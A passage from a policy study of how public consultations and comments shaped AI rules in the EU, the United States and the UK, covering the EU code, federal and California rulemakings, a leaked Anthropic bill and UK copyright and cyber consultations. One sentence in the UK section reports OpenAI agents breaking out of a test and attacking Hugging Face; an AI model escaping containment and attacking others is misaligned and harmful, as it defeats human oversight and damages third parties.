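Providers' threat not to sign may have mattered more than the workshops. A provider that dislikes the code can decline to sign it and show in some other way that it complies with the Act, whereas an American company that dislikes a rule can sue but must obey the rule if it loses. The Commission was known to want signatures, and campaign groups had nothing comparable to withhold. This pressure would have existed even if every participant had attended the same meetings. It probably explains some of the late cuts, although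 that is a guess.

### Do repeated drafts solve the problem of late comments?

Repeated drafts solve part of the problem with a single late round of consultation, in which people comment on a text that officials have already settled among themselves. The code's first draft included questions under most of its difficult points, and the chairs answered many of them in later drafts. For instance, they asked in November 2024 which cybersecurity standards should apply, and by March 2025 the draft specified a level of protection against skilled attackers who are not working for a state.

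Further rounds also let people react to how drafters use earlier comments. In the third draft, the chairs added a way for companies to reuse safety work from an earlier model when releasing a closely related one. They worried that a loose definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked participants to criticise the wording. No logical outgrowth doctrine applied, so the chairs could publish the new idea and wait for replies.

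The short schedule limited what the consultation rounds could achieve. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and published the second three weeks after the deadline, which left them about 17 submissions a day to process, including weekends, while they redrafted. They said they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details, and warned that an unchanged passage might be one they had not reached yet. The second draft received 336 submissions. Responding to three rounds in under five months was also harder for small organisations than for large companies, which could give each draft to their own lawyers and engineers.

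The more serious weakness is that participants can't comment on changes made after the last draft. The chairs had 102 days between the end of comments on the third draft and the final code, longer than the two earlier gaps combined. In that time they dropped the separate whistleblower commitment and the measure on other people's datasets. According to Torchio and Goodger, they also dropped the commitment to assess regularly whether a company's safety framework was adequate. No draft showing these cuts was published before the final code. The chairs explained their changes in the second and third drafts, but not in the final code.

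At this stage, participants had less protection than they would under American notice-and-comment, because they had almost no way to challenge unexplained cuts in court. A short extra round of comments on the near-final text would have helped, even if it had covered only changes since March. It would have slightly delayed a code that was already late, and a final draft would still have followed the comments, but the cuts made in that draft would probably have been smaller.

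Having four versions also makes the effect of feedback harder to summarise, because it depends on which draft the final code is compared with. The final code is much lighter than the second draft. Compared with the first, it is lighter on whistleblowing, publication and discrimination, more precise about outside evaluation, and firmer about copyright complaints. Dür and colleagues had the same difficulty with EU laws. Strategic drafting also remains possible, because the chairs could have put the indicators in the second draft partly so that they had something to give up. Their statement that they lacked time to write indicators for the first draft counts mildly against this, as does their reason for removing them.

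### Two consultations in 2026

The Commission used two methods for the AI texts that followed. One of these texts is a regulation on how the AI Office conducts enforcement proceedings against providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine these providers from August 2026, but requires it to set out the procedure and the providers' safeguards first. In 2026 the Commission opened a near-complete draft of the regulation for feedback.

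The other is a code of practice on marking AI-generated content. The AI Act requires providers to make such content detectable by machines, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Commission followed the same model as for the earlier code, holding an open consultation in autumn 2025, appointing independent chairs and setting up working groups. The first draft appeared on 17 December 2025, and participants had 37 days to comment, until 23 January 2026. This was longer than any round on the earlier code, although it again ran over Christmas. The timetable allowed for a second draft before the final text. Torchio and Goodger had suggested that this code would give the Commission a chance to show it could run the procedure better.

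| | Enforcement proceedings | Marking AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding regulation | Voluntary code |
| What outsiders first saw | A near-complete text | Open questions, then a first draft |
| Who could comment on a draft | Anyone | Participants and observers |
| Who has the last word | The Commission, after a vote by member states | The chairs, then the Commission's assessment |

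The draft regulation is the closer match to an American proposed rule, so comments would probably bring corrections and clarifications rather than a new approach. The AI Act also settles some of the questions outsiders might raise. For example, it gives companies that build on a model, but not campaign groups, a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and an implementing regulation cannot extend that right to campaign groups.

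It will also be harder to tell what caused any difference between the draft regulation and the adopted one, because member states vote on the text in a committee and may ask for changes that nobody proposed in public. In the marking code, changes between the first and second drafts can at least be compared with the written feedback from that round. Both texts still go through a final stage after public comment has closed, and several commitments disappeared from the general-purpose code at that stage.

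## Have comments changed AI rules in the United States?

Comments probably led to cuts in at least one set of American AI rules, California's privacy rules on automated decisions, although the state's governor wanted similar cuts. There is much less evidence at the federal level. In many consultations on AI, the federal government has asked the public open questions without providing a draft that comments could change. The main proposed rule for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, lapsed after a change of president. The safety duties that now bind those companies come mostly from state statutes, and legislatures do not have to invite or answer comments on bills.

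### Who supplies the evidence

Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI at ten agencies. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with form letters and supplementary attachments. Of the 2,664 comments left, businesses had sent more than any other group. The findings therefore apply mainly to people and organisations that wrote at length, rather than to the ordinary commenter.

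In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times as many and government bodies 2.2 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

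Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the fear of "information capture", in which an industry gains control of a regulator by swamping it with technical material. They also found that 38 organisations, including campaign groups, universities, companies and trade associations, made more than half of all commenters' citations of their own work.

The study measures who supplied evidence but not whether anyone acted on it. Many of the dockets are requests for information, so they contain no proposed text to compare with a final version, and Tran and colleagues say they had no outcome to test influence against. They also kept only dockets that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, so a proposal that an agency dropped without replying to anyone would not appear in their data.

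Citations are also a poor guide to what persuades officials, because a company's knowledge of its own costs and equipment usually has no published source. A university may cite thirty articles that agency staff have already read.

### Open questions and a finished plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what an "AI Action Plan" should contain, and published it that July. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort the responses by topic and compared them with the plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups wrote more about how to develop it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns, such as security, policy and development.

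That is evidence of alignment, but not necessarily of influence. According to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, the notice requesting comments said the plan should ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies. A new executive order had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI for similar reasons. The administration and the companies agreed before anyone wrote in, so the plan might have looked much the same if no company had replied. Counting topics also cannot show which side a document takes. Two letters about copyright count as the same topic even if one asks for stronger protection and the other for an exemption.

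An earlier consultation shows alignment in a different direction. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, asked for views on models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counted 326 responses, including 241 from individuals and 30 from companies. Anonymous individuals strongly favoured open models.

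The agency's report, published that July, recommended monitoring the risks and did not call for immediate restrictions, which was close to what supporters of open models wanted. But Aaronson and Moreno, who also studied consultations in Australia and Colombia, concluded that officials in all three countries did not appear responsive to what they heard. The agency could have reached a popular conclusion for its own reasons. Without an earlier draft to compare with the report, outsiders can't tell whether the agency changed its position.

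### The federal reporting rule

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule for frontier developers and gave the public 30 days to comment (Federal Register, 2024). Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed that companies notify it every quarter if, in the past quarter, they had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or acquired a very large computing cluster, or if they planned to do either in the next six months. The training threshold was ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

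BIS would then send each company questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds.

By then BIS had already contacted some of those companies. In January 2024, eight months before the public first saw a text, it sent a mandatory survey to firms it identified as building such models. BIS said the president's 2023 order dictated much of what companies had to report, and it asked for views mainly on how often they should report, how to store the data and where to set the thresholds. Commenters could therefore hope to change the details of the rule, but the White House had set its purpose.

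Business groups concentrated on how often companies would report:

- In CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies asked for reports once or twice a year, and 60 days to answer questions. It also wanted BIS to develop the questionnaire through an open consultation.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, wanted annual reports only.
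- The software industry's association also objected to quarterly reports in SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024), and asked BIS to consider the rules of other countries.

BIS had estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if it covered 15 of them. The Chamber said a survey of its members suggested this was too low, and CCIA said the same "based on industry experience". Neither group cited a published source for this. Only the companies could have given BIS better figures, so a comment can matter even if it cites nothing.

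Safety groups supported the rule. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, asked BIS to require extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened and to base the reporting schedule on how long large training runs usually take. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the requirements and urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wanted BIS to set thresholds by how well a model performs instead of by the computing power used to train it.

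Some of these requests would have been easy to grant. CCIA and the Chamber both asked what a company had to do about a cluster it had already reported. Under the preamble, a company with nothing new could send a simple notification, but the proposed binding text allowed this only for companies with no reportable activity. BIS could have fixed the gap with one sentence. It had also invited alternatives to the quarterly schedule, so it could probably have moved to annual reports, or added MIRI's extra reports, without a second proposal.

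President Trump took office 101 days after comments closed and revoked the order on which the rule rested, so it is unknown which requests BIS would have accepted. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text collected in November 2024. The comments did not defeat the rule, since even its critics mostly asked for changes rather than withdrawal.

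The timetable mattered more than the comments. BIS took more than ten months after the president's order to publish its proposal, then gave the public one month to comment. If BIS had published the draft in the spring of 2024, it might have adopted a final rule before the election. The next administration would then normally have had to consult the public before repealing it.

### Two drafts on misuse

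The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, wrote guidelines instead of binding rules. In July 2024, its AI Safety Institute published a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advised developers on how to anticipate, measure and reduce the chance that people would use their models to cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. ITIF called the draft's focus on what a model can do a far better starting point than computing power alone.

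The institute published a second draft in January 2025 and said it had taken account of comments. The new draft included more advice on evaluating models and on chemical, biological and cyber risks. It also covered open models in more detail and put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Supporters of open models had long argued for that test, because a model that provides only information already in libraries adds little danger.

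This is reasonable evidence of influence, since the drafters credited commenters and both versions are public. But the institute did not list which comment led to which change, and had no legal duty to, because the guidelines were voluntary. The change also had little practical effect. The second draft came out days before the new president took office, and NIST had not issued a final version by June 2025, when the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies could still use the draft, but it was unfinished and the office that wrote it had new priorities.

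### California's rules on automated decisions

In California, an AI rulemaking did reach a final text. The California Privacy Protection Agency, created by a 2020 ballot measure, had to write rules on software that uses personal data to make decisions about people. It asked for early views in 2023, discussed several drafts at public meetings, and held a formal comment period from November 2024 to 19 February 2025.

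The draft would have required businesses to warn people before using automated decision software, let them opt out in many cases and explain how the software reached its result. Companies and trade associations said the draft covered too much ordinary software, cost too much and went beyond the agency's powers. Privacy groups and unions wanted to keep the broad coverage, partly because employers use these tools to manage workers. The agency published a narrower text in May 2025 and adopted the rules in July. The state office that reviews regulations approved them in September, and the duties on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

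| | Draft, November 2024 | Final rules, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Makes a decision, replaces human judgement or substantially helps a person decide | Replaces human judgement, or substantially replaces it |
| Targeted advertising | Covered when based on profiles of people's behaviour | Not covered |
| Decisions covered | Included finance, housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, jobs and health care |
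| Training AI on personal data | Opt-out right for some uses, and a risk assessment | Risk assessment only, for some uses |

The narrower definition of the software probably matters most. Suppose an employer uses a program to score job applicants, and a recruiter then decides whom to interview. The draft would have covered the program if its score was a key factor in the decision. The final rules do not cover it if the recruiter understands the score, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to overrule the program. An employer can now avoid the duties by giving a person a real role in the decision, which is arguably good for applicants unless the recruiter approves nearly every score.

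The draft clearly changed in the direction business had asked for, but the cause is less certain. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 warning that the draft went too far. One of the agency's five board members, Alastair Mactaggart, had already voted against opening the formal process because he thought the draft was too broad. He had led the campaign for the ballot measure, so his objection was hard to dismiss as lobbying. The board was also publicly discussing cuts to the draft before the governor's letter arrived.

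Industry comments therefore gave reasons to board members who were already doubtful, when the governor wanted the same thing. The comments were probably one of several causes. Potter's model describes a similar process in which an agency uses outside feedback to deal with politicians, but here the feedback and the politicians supported the same outcome.

California's procedure leaves a better record than the federal one. State law requires an agency to summarise every objection or recommendation and explain how it changed the text in response, or why it did not. If the agency makes significant changes that are closely enough related to the original proposal, it must also show them to the public for at least 15 more days before adopting them. Critics of the cuts could therefore see and oppose them before they became final, which participants in the EU code could not do with its last cuts.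 The critics did object, but the agency kept the narrower approach.

These are privacy rules, not frontier safety rules. They deal with decisions about individuals and affect many businesses that would have fought a broad draft. A rule on catastrophic risks would cover only a few companies.

### From an expert report to a state law

California regulates frontier developers by statute. State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. In July 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent a letter offering to support the bill if it was amended. In August Wiener removed plans for a new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. He said the amendments addressed the concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

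That is better evidence of influence than most federal dockets provide, because the person who changed the text explained why. Anthropic got the changes without a comment period. Other companies still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published a draft report in March 2025 and a final version in June. Both versions recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check the companies' claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of serious incidents.

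*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes a chapter on the feedback submitted through an online form. The group received more than 60 submissions, in addition to earlier comments from expert reviewers. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the submissions, a far more even mix than in the open-weights consultation, which drew many more responses. People asked for clarifications, criticised the substance and suggested subjects for later research. The chapter explains how the group used this feedback but does not identify who made which point, because respondents had been promised privacy on the form.

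That promise may have encouraged candour, since an engineer could criticise a policy their employer preferred. It also makes influence harder to study. An outsider can compare the March and June versions but can't link a change to a particular group unless that group published its submission, as some did.

The report was advisory, and Wiener used it to rewrite a new bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, along with annual outside audits starting in 2030. The bill Newsom signed on 29 September did not require the audits, although the experts had recommended outside checks. A comment from March could therefore affect anyone's duties only if its influence lasted through the experts' revision, the senator's drafting and the legislature's amendments.

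The final law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not punish employees who raise certain concerns. The law resembles the experts' approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what the companies say. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, traces this approach to the report. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

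People can write to legislators, speak at hearings and lobby for amendments, and California's committees list the organisations for and against each bill. But no statute requires a legislature to consider those views or give reasons for rejecting them, and a court will not strike down a law because its sponsor ignored a good argument. The Administrative Procedure Act imposes such duties on federal agencies, and California's version imposes them on state agencies, so neither law applied when Wiener dropped the audits.

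### The bill Anthropic drafted

A company can try to influence a statute by drafting the bill itself. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require outside evaluators to check frontier models for catastrophic risks and would replace several state laws, including SB 53. This resembles the case in which a company gave the EPA a complete regulation before the agency had begun work, except that a leak let the public see this text early.

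*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

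Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July after circulating a discussion draft in June. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the fullest case that Anthropic's version is weaker. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators would certify themselves, without a licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That seems likely, because developers have an obvious reason to choose the gentler of two lawful evaluators.

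The court procedure drew similar criticism. Judges would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell them to weigh the harm of releasing it. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Calvin thinks these provisions would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

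There is a case for Anthropic's approach. Hashim attributes the company's caution to having been the target of a "capricious executive branch". A court would stop officials from blocking a model to punish a company they disliked, which would protect Anthropic's competitors too. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Its thresholds for harm follow California's.

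Protecting against arbitrary officials is a good reason to have a court, but it does not require giving the judge a one-sided instruction. Congress could keep the court and tell it to consider both the harm of blocking a model and the harm of releasing it. The need for that protection is also a weak reason to leave evaluators without standards.

Anthropic responded within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. Because Anthropic was responding to public criticism, the critics very probably had some influence on what it said it would do. But its promise to revise the wording covered only part of the draft, and the company could still decide what to rewrite.

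In this unusual late-stage consultation, a regulated company wrote the draft, outsiders commented on the complete text after it leaked, and the company agreed to change some of it. Without the leak, the first public version might have been a bill already introduced in Congress, and critics would then have been arguing against a sponsor with a position to defend. The FRONTIER Act's drafters deliberately gained a similar benefit by circulating a discussion draft before introducing their bill.

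The draft would also have reduced opportunities to comment later. According to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Agencies propose rules only on subjects they can regulate, so the public would have no right to comment on those questions. Anyone who wanted stronger standards would have to persuade Congress to pass another law. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said a bill that displaces state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

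### What California and New York have left to decide

SB 53 leaves many practical questions open. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list three that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Sorting matters because an office that reads hundreds of reports in the order they arrive could miss the most serious one.

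From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, such as the definition of a frontier developer. The department must take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, but the law does not specify how to collect it. The recommendations go to the legislature, which can ignore them.

A California agency that wants to issue a regulation must normally publish a proposal, allow at least 45 days for comments and answer each one. The state also bars agencies from enforcing general standards that have not gone through this procedure, although people often disagree about what counts as one. The Office of Emergency Services could reasonably design a reporting form without a full rulemaking, but a form that demanded much more than the law does would be easier to challenge.

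Companies and experts will probably take part well before any such proposal. *Trust but Verify* is an example of this early advice, and its contributors show how small the field is. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 expert group, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that their work on the report served those employers. But an official who needs to know how developers test their models will find it easier to call a former co-author than to wait for a stranger's comment.

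Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027. It makes an office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for overseeing frontier developers and lets that office write rules. New York agencies normally have to accept comments on a proposed rule for 60 days and publish an assessment of them. A proposal from the office would be a good test of whether comments can change frontier safety rules, because outsiders could compare the draft, the comments, the assessment and the final text.

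Congress may prevent that test. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

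## Have UK consultations on AI changed policy?

The UK government made a large change to its copyright policy after a consultation on AI and copyright, and another consultation improved the details of a voluntary code on cyber security. The main consultation on AI regulation changed little. The government has not published a draft law for frontier AI, so it has not consulted the public on one. However, the developers that such a law would govern already work closely with a government institute.

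### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, apply five principles to AI in their own fields, including safety and fairness. It proposed no new AI law or regulator. The government expected to later give existing regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, and it asked whether people agreed with that.

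The consultation closed in June 2023. According to *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, officials received 409 written responses and also drew on roundtables, technical workshops and one-to-one meetings. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied on 6 February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

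The department kept its framework, gave regulators guidance and £10 million for skills and tools, and left the legal duty for later. *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation* (Sanchez-Graells, 2024) found "very little movement" from the original proposals. Computer Weekly reported that the technology industry welcomed the outcome.

The main new element in the government's response was some "initial thinking" about binding rules for the developers of the most capable models. Respondents may have encouraged this, but the more visible causes were an international summit on AI safety that the government hosted between the consultation and the response, and an institute it set up in the same period to test advanced models. The response came about 33 weeks after the consultation closed, nearly three times as long as Cabinet Office guidance allows without an explanation.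 Such a long gap makes it harder to attribute policy changes to the consultation.

Despite the small amount of change, outsiders may have influenced the policy before the white paper appeared, because the government had outlined the same approach in July 2022 and invited views on it then. The white paper also contained no legal text, so nobody can follow its obligations from draft to final version. A researcher would instead have to compare each organisation's response with two long policy documents, but the department published only a summary of the responses.

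### The cyber security code

In May 2024 DSIT published a complete draft code of practice on the cyber security of AI and invited comments until August. This is the British consultation on AI that most resembles American notice-and-comment, although the code is voluntary. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* covered threats to AI systems, such as an attacker tampering with a model's training data, but not AI safety or the threats that AI poses to other computers. The department planned to publish the code and then use it as the basis for a global technical standard.

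Labour came to power in a general election during the consultation, but the new government kept the plan. DSIT published the final code at the end of January 2025, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced it to Parliament in *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security* (2025). According to *New AI Cyber Security Code of Practice published* (2025), a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland, 80% of respondents had supported the department's approach.

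In its response, DSIT said technical feedback had helped it update the code. The final version added a thirteenth principle, on how to dispose safely of data and models that a company no longer needs. The department also wrote a guide with examples of how different organisations could follow the code. These changes resemble the clarifications that American agencies grant most readily.

Comments probably influenced these details. The officials who made the changes credited the feedback, both versions are public, and the new ministers had no obvious political reason to care about the disposal of old models. The evidence would be stronger if the department had published the comments behind each change. Staff might have noticed a gap as basic as disposal without the comments, since older security standards already cover it for other software.

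The consultation did not change the decision to have a code. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, told the department that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code, but the department published one anyway. An organised industry can therefore fail to stop a measure, although this code was voluntary and some techUK members supported it.

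The 80% figure may also give a false impression of how companies as a whole divide, because a trade association's response normally counts once, however many companies it represents. People who reply to a technical consultation like this are also likely to work in security, which would incline them to favour a security code.

### Copyright and AI

The law on copyright affects who may copy books, music and pictures to train AI models. In Britain a company that copies protected works for commercial training needs a licence. The government consulted on changing this from December 2024 to February 2025 and set out four options:

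| Option | What it would do | Share of responses on the government's online portal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright by requiring licences in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Let developers copy works for training, with few restrictions | Under 2% |
| 3 | Let developers copy works unless the owner has opted out | 3% |

The government said it preferred option 3. Stating a preference is lawful under the Gunning principles if ministers remain open to changing their minds, but it gave writers and musicians a specific proposal to oppose. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the consultation received more than 11,500 responses, around 10,000 of them through the portal. About 300 of the portal responses backed the government's preference.

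On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option" (Computer Weekly, *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, 2026). This is a much larger change than either of the other consultations produced, and it came from a campaign dominated by individuals, who are usually among the least successful commenters in American studies.

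Option 1 had the most support, but the government backed none of the four options, so the law remains unchanged, as 7% of respondents had wanted. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, the government played down the totals, noting that they partly reflected the large number of replies from creators and the creative industries, while respondents from the technology sector favoured options 3 and 2.

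The government therefore dropped the proposal creators disliked but did not adopt the one they wanted, much as happened with the retail investors who wrote to the SEC. A government can drop an unpopular plan without new legislation, but to strengthen copyright it has to pass a law and face the companies that oppose it.

Pressure from Parliament added to the effect of the responses. Kathy Berry and Noelle Huang of the law firm Linklaters write in their account of the reports that the House of Lords tried to add provisions on AI and copyright to a data bill while ministers were still considering the responses. The two Houses compromised on a legal duty to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI. Ministers published both on the day Kendall spoke. By then they had admitted that declaring a preference was a mistake, according to Slaughter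 and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

The change has at least three plausible causes besides the responses: the Lords, a public campaign by well-known artists, and the replacement of Kyle by Kendall in September 2025. The first two are hard to separate from the responses, because largely the same people were behind all of them. Similarly, Judge-Lord found that campaigns in the United States seemed to work mainly by drawing in legislators. The creative industries as a coalition very probably influenced the policy, but it is uncertain whether the 11,500 responses added much to the pressure from the campaign and the peers.

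Past events support the view that the coalition influenced policy. In 2022, an earlier government announced a broad copyright exception for AI training, then abandoned it the next year after the creative industries objected. A later attempt to get AI companies and the creative industries to agree on a voluntary code also failed.

The dispute over AI and copyright is unresolved. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says all options remained open in March, but Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) concludes that the government had ruled out option 2. Ministers promised to gather more evidence on licensing and transparency, and to consult that summer on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or appearance. The list of planned bills in May 2026 included nothing on AI and copyright.

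Compared side by side, the three consultations suggest that outsiders had more effect on the basic policy when they also had allies in Parliament:

| | White paper | Cyber security code | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public saw | A framework and questions | A full draft code | Four options, one preferred |
| Change in the basic policy | Very little | None | Preferred option dropped |
| Change in the details | Some funding and guidance for regulators | An extra principle, other updates and a guide | No legal text to change |
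| Evidence of influence | Weak | Fairly good for details | Good for the coalition, uncertain for the responses alone |

### Where a frontier AI law stands

In July 2024 the new Labour government used the King's Speech, which lists the laws it hopes to pass, to promise legislation that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A draft bill was due by the end of that year. Some 20 months after the promise, Computer Weekly complained in *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) that there had been "no bill, no consultation and very little comment". Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) notes that the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills and did not mention further regulation of AI.

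The government then looked at a quicker option, which was to change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that he was considering changes. He mentioned the reporting of near misses and better protection against loss of control, which means AI systems escaping human oversight (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said ministers would discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, but he did not promise a public consultation.

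Ministers tabled a new clause within a fortnight, which was too little time for a department to run an ordinary consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill had already reached the House of Lords, so outsiders who wanted different wording had to find a peer to propose it or persuade MPs when the bill returned to the Commons.

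Urgency is a fair defence of the speed, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, and a power to inspect developers would be useful after an incident like that. But a broad power leaves many decisions for later, including which companies to inspect and what they must hand over. If ministers settle these in regulations or guidance, they could still consult on a draft.

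The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published its own proposals on 18 November. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) starts from the fact that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and identifies ten gaps:

- The country has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable.
- Before release, officials have no legal right to examine a model, nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims, and companies do not have to submit evidence that a model is safe. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company are also insufficient.
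- Once a model is in use, companies do not have to report incidents, and the state lacks the power to restrict or stop the model. Safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, are too weak.
- Victims lack adequate remedies, and whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

The committee recommended action on each gap. It also thought five approaches might be needed together: targeted legislation on known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. These recommendations go well beyond the inspection and testing powers Smith describes in the October clause. Ministers do not have to follow them, but by convention they reply to a committee within two months.

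Ministers have since sounded reluctant to legislate. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Two months earlier, Narayan had promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese 2026) describes a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

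Reynolds's worry resembles the problem the drafters of the EU code faced, because companies could refuse to sign it. If ministers expect developers to withhold models, the developers can influence a law without commenting on it or even making a threat. Acs and Coglianese call the American version of this a chilling effect. This influence is hard to prove in Britain, since ministers may simply prefer to avoid regulation. The worry also depends heavily on what the law would require. Developers still sell their models in California despite its frontier safety law, though leaving their home state would be harder than delaying a release in Britain.

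### The AI Security Institute and the developers

The government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models. It employs more than 100 technical specialists. It is not a regulator and depends on developers to let it examine their models before release. Its staff therefore talk regularly to the companies that a frontier law would cover, and ministers would surely ask those staff for advice on any draft.

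This access has been unreliable. MPs reported in May 2024 that the institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release, as Rowe describes in *MPs on AI*. In 2026 the American government asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with the institute. It had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan's statement the next day described weeks of work with the developers and the US government to keep the access, including at a gathering of developers hosted by the King in Scotland. He confirmed that the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

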